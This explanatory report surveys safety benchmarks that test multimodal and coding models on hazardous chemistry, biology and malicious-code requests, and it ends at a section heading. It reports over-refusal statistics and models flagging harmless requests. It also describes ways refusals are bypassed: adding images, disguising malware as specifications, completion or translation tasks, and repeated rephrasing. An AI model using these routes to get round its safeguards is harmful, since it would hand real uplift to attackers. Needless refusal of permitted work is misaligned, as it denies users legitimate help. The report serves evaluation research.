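# Testing multimodal AI models for extreme risks across text, code, image and video

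## What the tests measure and which risks count as extreme

A multimodal large language model (MLLM) is a language model that accepts images, and often video, as well as text. Most widely used AI assistants now run on MLLMs. Developers train them to decline requests that could help someone do serious harm, and researchers use safety benchmarks to check whether the training worked. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of requests with a procedure for grading the answers.

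A user who wants a model's help with a toxic agent, malicious software or a weapon can write out the request, ask for code, upload a photograph with a vague question about it, or upload a video. Researchers call these forms of input modalities. A model that refuses a request in one modality may answer it in another, so researchers test each one separately.

### How a model takes in text, code, images and video

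A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are typically a word or part of a word. Software splits the user's message into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers, called a vector. The model uses that sequence of vectors to compute its answer one token at a time. Code is processed the same way, with brackets and variable names also becoming tokens, so a "code" test is technically a text test in which the request or the answer is a program. Lu, Qian and colleagues (2024) made this point about code in *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond*, an early study of all four input types, and added that a video is essentially a list of images.

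*CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of combined image and text requests, describes the typical design of a model that accepts images. The developer starts with a finished text model and attaches a visual encoder, a network that turns the picture into numerical features. A projection module then converts those features into vectors of the kind the text model already handles, which join the words in the input as if they were additional tokens. Some newer models, including Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-Omni, instead encode text, images, audio and video natively into one shared token space, according to *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

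Models usually receive video as a sample of still frames, and tests differ in how densely they sample. *Video-SafetyBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 16 frames from each ten-second clip. *OutSafe-Bench* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used one frame per second and capped clips at five minutes, or 300 frames. At one frame per second, an action lasting half a second can fall between two frames, and if the model never receives it, a harmless answer isn't evidence that the model is safe.

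### Why adding vision can weaken refusals

After its initial training on a very large body of text, a language model will continue almost any passage, harmful or not. In refusal training, developers then train the model on example conversations that show it declining dangerous requests. They also collect ratings of competing answers and adjust the model to favor the kind rated higher. In the typical design, much of this training happens on text before developers attach the visual encoder, so the refusals depend on patterns the model learned from words.

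Attaching even a blank or irrelevant picture can lead a model to answer a harmful request that it would decline as plain text, according to earlier studies cited in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025). In the paper's own experiments, models with a larger distance between their internal representations of images and of text were more likely to answer harmful requests. The paper proposes shrinking this distance during pretraining so that the refusals learned on text still work when an image is attached.

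Later work examines the model's internal vectors. In a text model, researchers can find a "refusal direction" along which the vectors for requests it refuses separate from those for requests it answers. In simplified form, let *h* be the vector for a request and *r* the refusal direction. The model tends to refuse when the product *r·h* is high. Adding an image shifts the vector by some drift *d*, so the product becomes *r·h + r·d*. If *r·d* is negative, harmful requests fall below the level that triggers a refusal, and if it is positive, harmless ones rise above it. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) reports that, with non-text input, the harmful requests a model refuses and those it answers also lie closer together along the refusal direction, so the direction no longer separates them reliably. A uniform shift would not produce this effect.

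However, *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports that refusal directions found on text also work on images and video, though unevenly across models and layers, and with some refusal of safe inputs. Correcting for the shift and then strengthening the direction made models safer on both images and video, without any multimodal safety data. A model that answers a dangerous picture probably still has the refusal behavior it learned from text, but processes the picture in a distorted form that fails to trigger it.

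Refusal rates also depend on the kind of answer requested. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares harmful requests for an answer in words with versions of the same requests that ask the model to mark a place in the image. On three test sets, five models refused an average of 62.9%, 75.9% and 43.8% of the requests for words, but only 19.4%, 16.7% and 12.7% of the requests for marks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rates of the five, but its rate still fell from 86.0% to 39.6% on one set. VisionReasoner-7B, a small model that writes out its reasoning, argued for refusal in 64.5% of cases on another set and then marked a target in over 99% of them.

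### Refusal rate, attack success rate and over-refusal

Those percentages are refusal rates: the share of requests that a model explicitly declines. The companion measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers with harmful help. Researchers use the word "attack" even when the request is a plain question with no trick in it. For *N* harmful requests,

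$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{answer } i \text{ gives harmful help}]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Some researchers also report a conditional attack success rate (C-ASR), which counts only the requests that the model understood.

Because there are thousands of answers to grade, the grader is usually a judge model, an AI model that reads each request and answer and decides whether the answer gives harmful help. CSR-Bench uses GPT-5-Nano, which gives each answer a 0 or a 1. Video-SafetyBench uses Qwen-2.5-72B, which rates harmfulness from 1 to 5, and an attack counts as successful if the rating is above 2.85. The attack success rate (ASR) therefore depends on the judge and its threshold as well as on the model under test.

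Suppose a tester sends a model 200 harmful requests. The model declines 120, gives harmful help in 50, and misreads the question or gives a vague, useless reply in the other 30. The refusal rate is 120/200, or 60%, and the ASR is 50/200, or 25%. These do not add up to 100% because the remaining 30 responses count toward neither rate. Treating every response that was not a refusal as a successful attack would give an ASR of 40%, which is too high. The tester then sends 100 harmless requests that sound alarming, and the model declines 12, so the over-refusal rate is 12%.

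Over-refusal needs its own test because a model that declined everything would have a perfect ASR of zero. Wang and colleagues' benchmark tests models as content filters, which label requests safe or unsafe without answering them. The small model Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 80.3 out of 100 for safety on harmful requests, but it also flagged 79% of harmless image requests whose wording resembled an attack, and 99% of image items from which the researchers had blanked out the harmful content. Its safety score therefore came largely from flagging requests indiscriminately. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a better model, still flagged 37% of the harmless image requests. CSR-Bench shows a similar trade-off across 16 models tested as assistants, where those with better safety scores often refused more benign requests.

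### Willingness, capability and uplift

An attack success rate (ASR) measures whether a model will help when someone asks, but not whether the help is any good. Under Video-SafetyBench's grading instructions, the judge checks whether an answer contains harmful content and, in one version, whether it gives specific details, but not whether those details are correct. Fluent instructions that would fail at the first step can therefore count as a successful attack.

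A capability test measures whether the model can do a hazardous task. Evaluators set problems that require the relevant knowledge or skill and mark the answers right or wrong. A refusal hides whether the model has that ability, so evaluators may ask the developer for a version with fewer safeguards.

A third question is how much better people do at a hazardous task with the model than without it, a difference researchers call uplift. Measuring uplift requires human participants. Typically, one group attempts a safe stand-in for the task with the model, and another attempts it with ordinary resources such as a search engine. If 30 people in 100 succeeded with the model and 24 in 100 without it, the uplift would be six percentage points. A model that can help and does not refuse can still provide little uplift if the same information is easy to find elsewhere, or if the hard part of the task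 is manual skill or getting materials.

Early tests already showed a difference between a model's willingness to answer a dangerous question and its ability to help someone do harm. When Lu and colleagues asked models available in January 2024 about chemical hazards, Mixtral answered without much detail, perhaps because it knew too little chemistry, while Gemini Pro knew the chemistry well but often failed to recognise that a substance was dangerous. Both models' answers would raise an attack success rate (ASR), but only Gemini Pro's would worry a chemist. Their developers have long since replaced these models, but newer benchmarks still don't separate willingness from ability. CSR-Bench's Harm Enablement class, for example, covers guidance that would increase someone's real-world capability to do harm, known as uplift, but the score comes from a judge model that reads the answer, and no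 person tries to use the guidance.

The reverse case, a highly capable model with a low attack success rate (ASR), matters more as models improve. Such a model is safe to the extent that its refusals hold, and occasional failures to refuse by a model that can do the harmful task may be worse than frequent failures by one that can't.

### Which requests belong in an extreme-risk category

An extreme-risk category is a type of request that could contribute to severe or widespread harm if fulfilled. Five categories recur in multimodal testing. Hazardous chemical and biological synthesis covers help with making or obtaining toxic substances, pathogens and toxins. Dangerous code means programs designed to damage, lock or take over computer systems. Weapon-building ranges from firearms and explosives to radiological and nuclear devices. Hacking advice is guidance in words on how to break into systems,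 rather than a finished program. Criminal planning is help with preparing an offence such as a robbery, a kidnapping or a violent attack.

These classes differ widely in how much harm they threaten. A biological weapon can kill people who were never near the person who released it. People also die in robberies, but the harm seldom reaches beyond those at the scene. Harm from code and hacking ranges from a stolen password to an attack on a hospital or a power grid. A strict definition of "extreme" would exclude robbery planning and most hacking requests. Many researchers include them anyway, partly because such requests are easy to depict in a picture or a short video.

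The studies do not agree on which risks count as extreme. For text, Lu and colleagues used "extreme risks" to mean chemical threats, and they put extreme risks in code under a separate heading from toxic content. Omni-UBench groups theft and other property crime with terrorism and genocide in one class, Illegal Activity and Crimes. Video-SafetyBench defines its Mass Violence subcategory to include any physical harm to "individuals or groups", which covers an ordinary assault.

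This is partly because of where the lists come from. Wang and colleagues built theirs from the safety policies of OpenAI and Meta and from earlier studies. Liu, Li and colleagues extended existing lists, including one from the MLCommons benchmark project. A company's policy covers everything it does not want its product to do, from nerve agents to trademark infringement. Lists drawn from these sources are broad and do not rank one class above another.

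### How three benchmarks divide the risks

Video-SafetyBench has 13 categories and 48 subcategories. One category, Indiscriminate Weapons, has subcategories for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive weapons. The other 12 are violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, and elections.

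*OutSafe-Bench*, by Yan and colleagues, uses nine risk categories: crime, violence and hate, discrimination, misinformation, privacy and property, morality, politically sensitive subjects, health, and copyright. It has no category for weapons. According to the supplement, the crime category includes instructions for crimes and encouragement of illegal acts, and the violence category includes gender-related hate and acts such as revenge or abuse. The supplement also shows that the image and video items come with an instruction to describe their content. Scores on these items therefore measure how risky the description is, not whether the model would help with a harmful request.

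Wang and colleagues use ten categories, none of them specifically for mass-casualty weapons. Their annotation policy puts making or trading illegal weapons under Illegal Activity and Crimes. It puts instructions for physical, biological or chemical weapons that may be legal but are still dangerous under Physical Harm, along with self-harm, sabotage of water and power systems, and animal cruelty. Physical Harm makes up 10.8% of about 184,000 samples, or nearly 20,000 items, and its score does not separate out results on the weapons items. Cybersecurity has its own category, which covers hacking, malware, phishing and deepfakes.

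| Benchmark | Categories | Mass-casualty weapons | Hacking and malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-SafetyBench | 13, with 48 subcategories | Own category, five subcategories | One subcategory of non-violent crimes |
| OutSafe-Bench | 9 | No category | No category |
| Omni-UBench | 10 | Split between two broad categories | Own category |

The number of categories is a poor guide to coverage. Omni-UBench's comparison of benchmarks lists 48 risks for Video-SafetyBench and 10 for itself, but the 48 are subcategories and the 10 are top-level categories. CSR-Bench has 61 types, but 16 of them are kinds of harmless request that a model might wrongly refuse. It groups its 27 safety types by how the model fails (enabling harm, misjudging a hazard or leaking private information), which helps with diagnosis but makes it hard to extract a figure for weapons.

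### What an average over all categories can hide

An overall ASR is an average of the category rates, weighted by how many test items the builders wrote for each category and not by how much harm a failure could do. In Video-SafetyBench, the weapons category has 200 of the 2,264 items, or 8.8%. A model that answered every weapons request and refused all the others would therefore have an overall ASR of 8.8%. It would rank as safer than GPT-4o, whose overall ASR on the benchmark's plainly harmful requests was 14.8%.

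Real results show the same effect in milder form. VideoLLaMA3-7B, a small model that anyone can download, gave harmful help on 33.7% of the plainly harmful requests overall and on 54.0% of those about weapons. For GPT-4o, the rates were 14.8% overall and 8.0% on weapons. All seven proprietary models had a lower ASR on weapons than overall, while 11 of the 17 open-source models had a higher one. Averaging over all 24 models hides this difference, because the two figures are then close, at 41.7% and 39.1%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are no guide to current systems, but averages can hide differences like this in any benchmark that mixes categories.

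Most of the failures that raise the better models' scores are mild. Video-SafetyBench counts it as a failure when a model gives tailored legal, medical or financial advice without a qualified person's review. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on 61.5% of the relevant requests but gave harmful help on none of the weapons requests. The advice category accounts for about two thirds of its overall attack success rate of 7.8%. Liu and colleagues calculate that advice makes up 8.5% of Video-SafetyBench, compared with 24.2% of MM-SafetyBench and 30% of FigStep, two older image benchmarks. A model's score could therefore differ by several points between these benchmarks even if it handled dangerous requests the same way in each.

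More elaborate scoring does not necessarily help. Yan and colleagues have judge models rate each answer on all nine risk categories, then calculate a score for each category by combining the nine ratings, weighted by how similar the categories are in meaning. A rating for violence therefore affects the score for crime, but the weights do not depend on severity.

Reporting the most serious categories separately would address this, but their rates would rest on few requests. VideoLLaMA3-7B's 54% on the 100 plainly worded weapons requests has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, which still leaves it clearly above the model's overall rate. Chemical weapons have only 20 such requests, so one changed answer moves the ASR by five points.

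## Testing text requests about hazardous chemicals and biology

Text items in this field are questions or instructions about toxic substances, pathogens or laboratory procedures. Some test whether a model can answer correctly, and others test whether it will refuse to answer.

### How researchers build an item

The writer starts by choosing a hazard. Using an official list makes this choice depend less on what the writer finds alarming. SOSBench, a benchmark of hazardous scientific requests, bases its 600 chemistry items on the standard that American emergency crews use to identify dangerous materials. Its 600 biology items draw on disease classifications, according to Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a large study of risks from advanced models.

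Someone who knows the field must also write or review the items, since a layperson can't tell which part of a procedure is difficult or sensitive. A group of academics and technical consultants developed the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to such weapons, and filtered out the most sensitive material before publishing it. SOSBench used a language model to expand and vary its requests, which produces many items quickly but leaves more for experts to check.

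Test designers also have to decide how much of the user's purpose to state. A refusal is clearly right if the request names a harmful aim. If it gives no aim, the model has to infer the danger from the substance and the procedure, and a refusal may turn away a student with a harmless purpose, so graders need a rule for such cases. He, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Control Risk for Potential Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in Science*, told their graders to assume that the user was malicious and lacked knowledge, and to judge how much harm such a user could do with the answer.

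A harmless counterpart keeps the topic and most of the vocabulary of a harmful request but asks for something safe. If the harmful request asks how to make a toxic substance, the counterpart might ask how to store it or treat someone exposed to it. A model that refuses both requests is probably reacting to the vocabulary.

Another weakness of published items is that a model may have seen them before the test, because developers collect training text from the internet. Its knowledge score will be too high if it memorised the answers, and its safety score will be too high if it learned to refuse the exact wording. Benchmark builders can keep their items private, or testers can reword public ones. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, varied the wording, tone and framing of 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and left scores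 on the original versions out of the final result. However, rewording can change what an item tests. A human rater compared a sample of the altered items with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm.

### Missing the hazard, or seeing it and helping anyway

A model may give harmful help because it doesn't recognise that a substance is dangerous, or it may recognise the danger and answer anyway. The attack success rate (ASR) counts both failures alike. To tell them apart, a tester can ask the model how hazardous each substance is and, in a separate conversation, ask for help with it. Separating the conversations prevents the question about hazard from making the model more cautious when it is asked for help.

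Let *q* be the share of substances that the model recognises as hazardous, *a* its ASR on those substances, and *b* its ASR on the ones it fails to recognise. Then

$$\text{ASR} = q\,a + (1-q)\,b$$

Suppose two models each face 100 pairs and each give harmful help 34 times. Model A recognises 70 of the substances. It helps with 7 of those and with 27 of the 30 it misses, so *a* is 10% and *b* is 90%. Model B recognises 95 substances and helps with 32 of them, plus 2 of the 5 it misses, so *a* is about 34%. Both have an ASR of 34%, but Model A would benefit from better chemical knowledge or a database in which to look substances up, while Model B usually recognises the substance and needs better refusal training.

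A correct answer to the toxicity question shows that the model had the knowledge, but not that it used that knowledge when it decided to help with a request.

### SciMT-Safety, the first chemical benchmark

The chemical probes in Lu and colleagues' 2024 study derive from SciMT-Safety, a benchmark that He and colleagues released in December 2023 and described as the first for the safety risks of AI in science. It has 432 harmful requests, which refer to substances in three ways, and a companion set of 115 harmless requests. Whether a model recognised a substance varied with how the request referred to it.

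He and colleagues tested 11 existing systems, including GPT-4, Claude 2, two sizes of Llama 2 and ChemCrow, which connects a language model to chemistry software. GPT-4 also judged the answers. It read background information on the substance and rated each answer from 1 (direct encouragement of danger) to 5 (completely harmless). The researchers instructed it to ignore any warnings in the answer, since a malicious user would ignore them.

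GPT-4 averaged 4.21, and SciGuard, a guarded system that the researchers built on GPT-4, averaged 4.86. Before it answers, SciGuard looks up the substance in chemical databases, checks how closely it resembles known hazards, and follows written safety rules. Both used the same model, so the gain came from the added information and rules. ChemCrow also gave safer answers than the plain models, and He and colleagues suggest that this was because its software supplied more information about each substance. The plain models therefore probably failed in some cases because they didn't recognize the hazard. The number of such cases can't be determined from this comparison, because SciGuard added information and rules together.

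SciGuard averaged 4.7 out of 5 for helpfulness on the harmless requests, against 4.4 for GPT-4, so it did not get its score by refusing everything. GPT-4 graded both itself and SciGuard, which is built on it. This is an obvious weakness, though three people who scored a sample of 60 answers from GPT-4 and other systems agreed fairly well with its ratings. All of these models are now obsolete, and the scores are mainly of historical interest.

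### Knowledge and refusal in mid-2025

Shanghai AI Lab ran a much broader test in July 2025, covering 18 models in 21 configurations because it tested some models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Three of the test's five chemistry benchmarks measure knowledge, and two measure refusal.

| Benchmark | Items | Measure | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Chemistry | 408 | Knowledge related to chemical weapons and explosives | 53.2% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 79.4% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
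| ChemBench, toxicity and safety | 675 | Knowledge of toxicity and chemical safety | 30.0% (Qwen 2.5 7B) | 47.7% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no reasoning) |
| SciKnowEval, toxicity prediction | 870 | Judging the toxicity of molecules | 39.8% (Mistral Small 3.1) | 62.9% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| SciKnowEval, HarmfulQA | 454 | Refusing harmful requests | 1.3% (Qwen 2.5 72B) | 92.7% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| SOSBench-Chemistry | 600 | Refusing harmful requests | 31.1% (Qwen 2.5 7B) | 93.9% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning) |

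Every model scored higher on WMDP-Chemistry than the human experts, who scored 43.3%, including small models that run on a single computer. But the human baseline comes from only two people, who worked without reference material on questions from a wide field. A specialist in one branch of chemistry could easily do poorly on the others. The questions are also multiple choice, and choosing an answer is much easier than planning and carrying out a procedure. Shanghai AI Lab cites earlier studies in which models with good WMDP scores gave people no significant advantage over using the internet. The scores do show that refusal training had not removed the models' knowledge of the subject.

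The refusal scores are harder to interpret. On HarmfulQA, ten of the 21 configurations refused fewer than 10% of the requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 4.2% of the requests on HarmfulQA and 75.4% on SOSBench, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning refused 29.5% and 93.9%, respectively. Every configuration except Llama 3.1 8B refused more often on SOSBench. This is surprising because the lab describes the HarmfulQA requests as explicitly harmful and says that SOSBench sometimes obscures the danger.

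The lab concludes that safeguards were weaker in chemistry than in biology. The HarmfulQA results support this, as GPT-4o refused 93.3% of the biology requests and 10.4% of the chemistry requests. The SOSBench results show the opposite. GPT-4o refused 56.0% of the biology requests and 76.4% of the chemistry requests, and 18 of the 21 configurations refused more in chemistry. At least part of this disagreement must come from differences between the benchmarks' questions. If many of HarmfulQA's chemistry questions resemble ordinary laboratory questions, low refusal rates on them are less worrying than they look. Testing harmless versions of the questions would help to settle this, but none of the five benchmarks measures over-refusal.

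The lab's written conclusions also describe the SOSBench results as worse than its own figures show. The lab writes that numerous models failed to refuse more than 60% of the chemistry requests, but its table shows only two, Qwen 2.5 7B and QwQ-32B.

### How knowledge and refusal relate across models

A model that knows more chemistry does not necessarily refuse harmful requests more or less often. The two weakest models on WMDP-Chemistry, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, scored within a point of each other, but Llama refused 87% of harmful requests and Qwen about 18%, averaged over the two refusal benchmarks. Among the most knowledgeable models, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 40% on average and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning refused 62%. Developers' choices in safety training probably explain more of these differences than the models' knowledge does.

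Reasoning had no consistent effect on refusal rates. On SOSBench-Chemistry, it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate from 78.4% to 93.9% but lowered Qwen 3 32B's from 72.2% to 41.8%.

Shanghai AI Lab also combines all five results into a single safety score:

$$S = \frac{(1-K_1)+(1-K_2)+(1-K_3)+R_1+R_2}{5}$$

The three *K* terms are accuracies on the knowledge benchmarks, and the two *R* terms are refusal rates. The formula gives a more knowledgeable model a lower score even if it refuses just as often. A chart of this score against general capability will therefore tend to slope downward whether or not more capable models refuse less often.

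The lab proposes 51.3% as an early-warning line, below which a model may need stronger safeguards. It calculated this figure from the experts' 43.3% on WMDP-Chemistry, a provisional 80% on the other two knowledge tests, and 80% for both refusal rates. Applying the same formula to the published results puts 20 of the 21 configurations below the line. Only Llama 3.1 8B is above it, at about 68%, because it refuses often and scores lower on the knowledge tests. If Gemini 2.5 Flash kept its knowledge scores but refused every harmful request, it would also be above the line, at about 64%.

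These models are more than a year old. Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but updated only five other risk areas, so it has no new chemistry or biology results to compare with those of July 2025.

### Refusal rates in late 2026

More recent figures come mostly from biology. *BioTIER* (2026) introduces a benchmark with one set of biological requests that models should refuse and another that they should answer. The best and worst of 52 models scored more than 90 percentage points apart on the requests they should refuse. A handful of models refused almost all of these requests, but most gave substantive answers to at least some. Most models also answered the large majority of the harmless requests.

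According to its developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model Beam handled 97.2% of BioTIER's 144 harmless requests as expected, all but about four, so over-refusal was rare on this test. It refused 62.9% and 67.3% of the requests in the two high-risk groups, which together have 398 items, and so failed to refuse about a third of the dangerous requests. The developer nevertheless rates Beam's effect on the risk of biological and chemical weapons as "Limited", a rating that also draws on tests of the model's knowledge.

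For one of those knowledge tests, Beam's developer reports accuracy with and without refusals. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 20, its accuracy is 60% over all questions and 75% over those it attempted. The higher figure is the better guide to what someone could get from the model if its refusals failed.

Emmerson and colleagues publish a single safety score out of 100 for each company, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together. Anthropic's models scored 85.7, OpenAI's 82.4, xAI's 65.4, Z.ai's 62.8, Google's 60.9, Alibaba's 53.6, Meta's 37.5, DeepSeek's 29.2 and Mistral's 9.4. Each score combines results from several benchmarks, so it isn't the percentage of requests that a company's models refused.

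Two models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, graded the items that needed a judge model, and those two companies top the ranking. On a sample of answers, the judges agreed with human raters about as well as the humans agreed with each other. This makes a large bias toward their own companies' models unlikely but does not rule out a small one. The ranking is more reliable at the extremes than between companies a few points apart.

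When Emmerson and colleagues counted only each model's worst answer across the altered versions of an item, instead of averaging all the answers, scores over all their risk categories fell by 14 to 37 points. A user who is refused can rephrase and try again, so the worst answer may be closer to what a persistent user would get.

### Classifiers that check the request and the answer

Developers can supplement the model's own refusals with classifiers, separate programs that label text as safe or unsafe. An input classifier checks the user's request and can block it before the model responds. An output classifier checks the answer, often while the model is still generating it, and can stop it partway.

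An output classifier can catch harmful answers to requests that looked harmless. If a user describes a substance in a way that neither the model nor the input classifier recognises, the answer may still name it or give a recognisable procedure. Developers can also update a classifier without retraining the main model, and can limit it to specific topics such as pathogens and toxic agents.

Layers of this kind can reduce the ASR a great deal. Let *m* be the share of harmful requests that the model would answer, and let *i* and *o* be the shares that the input and output classifiers miss. If the three fail independently, the share that gets through is

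$$\text{ASR} = m \times i \times o$$

With a model that answers 20% of harmful requests and two classifiers that each miss 10%, only 0.2% of harmful requests would get through if the failures were independent. In practice the failures overlap, because a request unusual enough to get past one layer is more likely to get past the next, so the true figure would be higher, perhaps much higher. Mistakes on harmless requests also add up, since a legitimate question has to pass all three checks. Wang and colleagues found over-refusal in models used as filters, which shows how large this problem can become on difficult cases.

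Classifiers also complicate testing, because a test of a hosted service measures the model and its classifiers together, while a test of downloaded weights measures the model alone. Anyone who runs the weights on their own hardware can leave the classifiers out. A blocked request may also return an error message or a half-finished answer instead of a polite refusal. For several of its biology tests, *Beam Model Technical Report* counts only an explicit expression of unwillingness as a refusal. Under such a rule, a block that cut off the answer without comment would not count.

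### Is it worth refusing textbook chemistry?

Much of the chemistry that a cautious model refuses to discuss is in undergraduate textbooks. Someone who wants to do harm can look it up in a few minutes, but students, teachers and safety officers lose a useful tool when the model refuses. The topic of a request is also a poor guide to intent because, as He and colleagues point out, a substance that is toxic to people may be useful in pest control or pain relief.

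This objection is stronger when few requests are harmful. Suppose a service receives a million chemistry questions, of which 100 come from people planning harm. If its safeguards wrongly block 1% of the harmless questions, a rate that would look excellent on a benchmark, they refuse about 10,000 legitimate questions to stop at most 100 dangerous ones.

Defenders of refusals reply that a model can offer more than a textbook because it can put specialist material into plain language, fit it to the user's situation and combine facts from different places. He and colleagues describe a program that plans chemical syntheses. Each reaction it proposed for certain toxic substances was standard textbook chemistry, but the complete routes were new. The program was specialised software, not a chatbot, and proposing a route is still a long way from carrying it out. But the example does show that an answer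 isn't harmless just because each step is in a textbook.

They can also point out that models don't have to refuse a whole subject. *BioTIER* reports that models can refuse more of the high-risk requests without refusing more of biology in general. This is good evidence that caution doesn't always burden ordinary users, but safe and dangerous requests may be harder to separate in chemistry, because many common industrial materials are toxic. A benchmark's harmless questions are also not a sample of what working scientists ask, and *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that refusal rates do not show the burden on legitimate users. A toxicologist whose routine questions resemble high-risk ones could meet refusals far more often than a 97.2% score on harmless requests would suggest.

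The objection is strongest for isolated facts found in any library. It is much weaker when the model helps plan a complete procedure or work out why one failed, because the model may then supply expertise that the user could not easily get from a book.

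## Testing code requests for malicious programs

A malicious program may run exactly as the model wrote it, whereas a user who gets a harmful answer about chemistry must still obtain materials and do laboratory work. Young and Moody (2026) therefore conclude in *Code as a Weapon* that models specialised for programming should refuse harmful requests more reliably than general chat assistants do.

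A user can also hide their purpose more easily in a request for a program than in a question. Programmers routinely describe software in a specification, which lists what each part takes in and what it should do. Backup software and ransomware both go through a disk and encrypt files, so parts of their specifications could look alike.

Security work is also dual-use, because defenders and attackers use the same techniques. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common weaknesses. Such a request could come from the company's own security team or from an intruder preparing a break-in.

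### Whole programs, fragments and agent tasks

In the simplest kind of test item, the model has to write a complete program. In a completion item, it has to fill a gap in malicious code. An agent item gives the model a working folder and tools to read and edit files and run commands, so it can test its code and fix the errors.

*RMCBench* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the first two kinds and added a third task, translating a malicious program into another programming language. The researchers collected malicious code from 392 public repositories, had GPT-3.5 summarise what the code did, and wrote requests based on the summaries. On average, the 11 models refused 60.8% of the requests that used openly malicious terms, 28.4% of those that only described what the program should do, 15.4% of completion items and 7.3% of translations. GPT-4's refusal rates fell in the same order, from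 75.0% to 4.4%.

Those models date from 2022 to early 2024, so the rates don't measure how current models behave. The benchmark also counts very different amounts of help as the same failure. In 80 of the 100 completion items, the missing code averaged only 3.8 lines, and someone who asks for a translation already has the whole program. Completing or translating a program probably adds less to a user's abilities than writing one from scratch, but each item has the same weight in RMCBench's overall refusal rate of 28.7%.

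*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that agents asked to carry out risky operations on a computer refused more often when given the code itself than when given a description of it in words. Guo and colleagues suggest that a description seems less risky because the agent has to interpret it before acting. Models seemed less careful with code than with words in RMCBench, but there the malicious code came with a routine editing task. Whether code weakens refusals therefore seems to depend on what the model has to do with it.

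### Separating programs from security knowledge

Many benchmarks mix requests for malicious programs with requests for explanations of how such programs work. Young and Moody (2026) argue in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* that the two should be scored separately. A finished program is ready to use, while a person still has to apply an explanation. Defenders also depend on open discussion of attack techniques, so refusing to explain them harms legitimate work more than refusing to write the programs.

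The mix of knowledge requests and program requests affects a model's overall score, as the mix of risk categories does. A model that refused 90% of knowledge requests and 40% of program requests would refuse 65% of a test set split evenly between the two, but only 50% of a set in which four requests in five were for programs.

Young and Moody separated the two kinds by having five judge models label each request and taking the majority label. *Code as a Weapon* applies this method to 6,675 requests from eight benchmarks and finds 4,748 requests for programs and 1,923 for knowledge. On the requests that both papers cover, the two panels of judges agreed 94.45% of the time. Young and Moody say that the panels have no judge in common, but both lists include Qwen3-Coder-Next. Since the panels agreed this often with four of the five judges changed, the labels don't depend much on which models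 assign them. However, all the judges were AI models, and people might label some requests differently.

There is some evidence that models treat the two kinds of request differently. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, a review of 13 sets of malicious-code requests, Young and Moody (2026) mention their own unpublished test of 13 programming models. Each model refused more knowledge requests than matching program requests, by between 4.5 and 71.8 percentage points. If this result holds up, these models are stricter about knowledge requests, which are the less dangerous kind.

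Some requests in these collections should not be refused. Scam2Prompt, a 2025 benchmark, consists of innocent-looking developer requests that had led models to write code containing the addresses of scam websites. The requests state no harmful aim, and the right response is a program without such addresses. A model that refused them would score well on a refusal test but fail to help an ordinary user. The collection in *Code as a Weapon* includes 1,377 of these requests.

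### Four grades of answer

A model can respond to a request for a malicious program with a refusal, a harmless skeleton, broken harmful code, or working harmful code. A skeleton outlines the program, perhaps with comments for teaching, but lacks the parts that would do damage. Broken code contains those parts, but an error stops it from running.

Suppose a tester sends the same 100 requests to two models and grades the answers as follows:

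| Grade | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 40 | 65 |
| Harmless skeleton | 10 | 5 |
| Harmful but broken code | 40 | 5 |
| Working harmful code | 10 | 25 |

If any harmful code counts as a success for the attacker, the attack success rate (ASR) is 50% for Model A and 30% for Model B. If only working code counts, the rates are 10% and 25%, which makes Model B more dangerous. Model B refuses more often, but most of its harmful programs work.

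Counting only working code understates the danger, because a competent programmer can repair broken code and a beginner can paste the error message back into the chat and ask for a correction. Counting everything that looks harmful overstates the danger, particularly for weaker models, so neither count is sufficient alone.

Judge models that only read the code have trouble with the lower grades. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with their own on 269 answers and found an overall weighted accuracy of 96.2%. But they considered 38 of the answers unclear, some of them meaningless scraps of malicious code, and GPT-4 labelled 27 of these as harmful. For MalwareBench, a 2025 benchmark with four quality levels, GPT-4o gave the same label as human experts on about 80% of a 300-answer sample. Merging the four levels into two raised the agreement to about 90%, so the judge was better at telling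 bad answers from good ones than at assessing how complete a program was.

### The main benchmarks and how they grade

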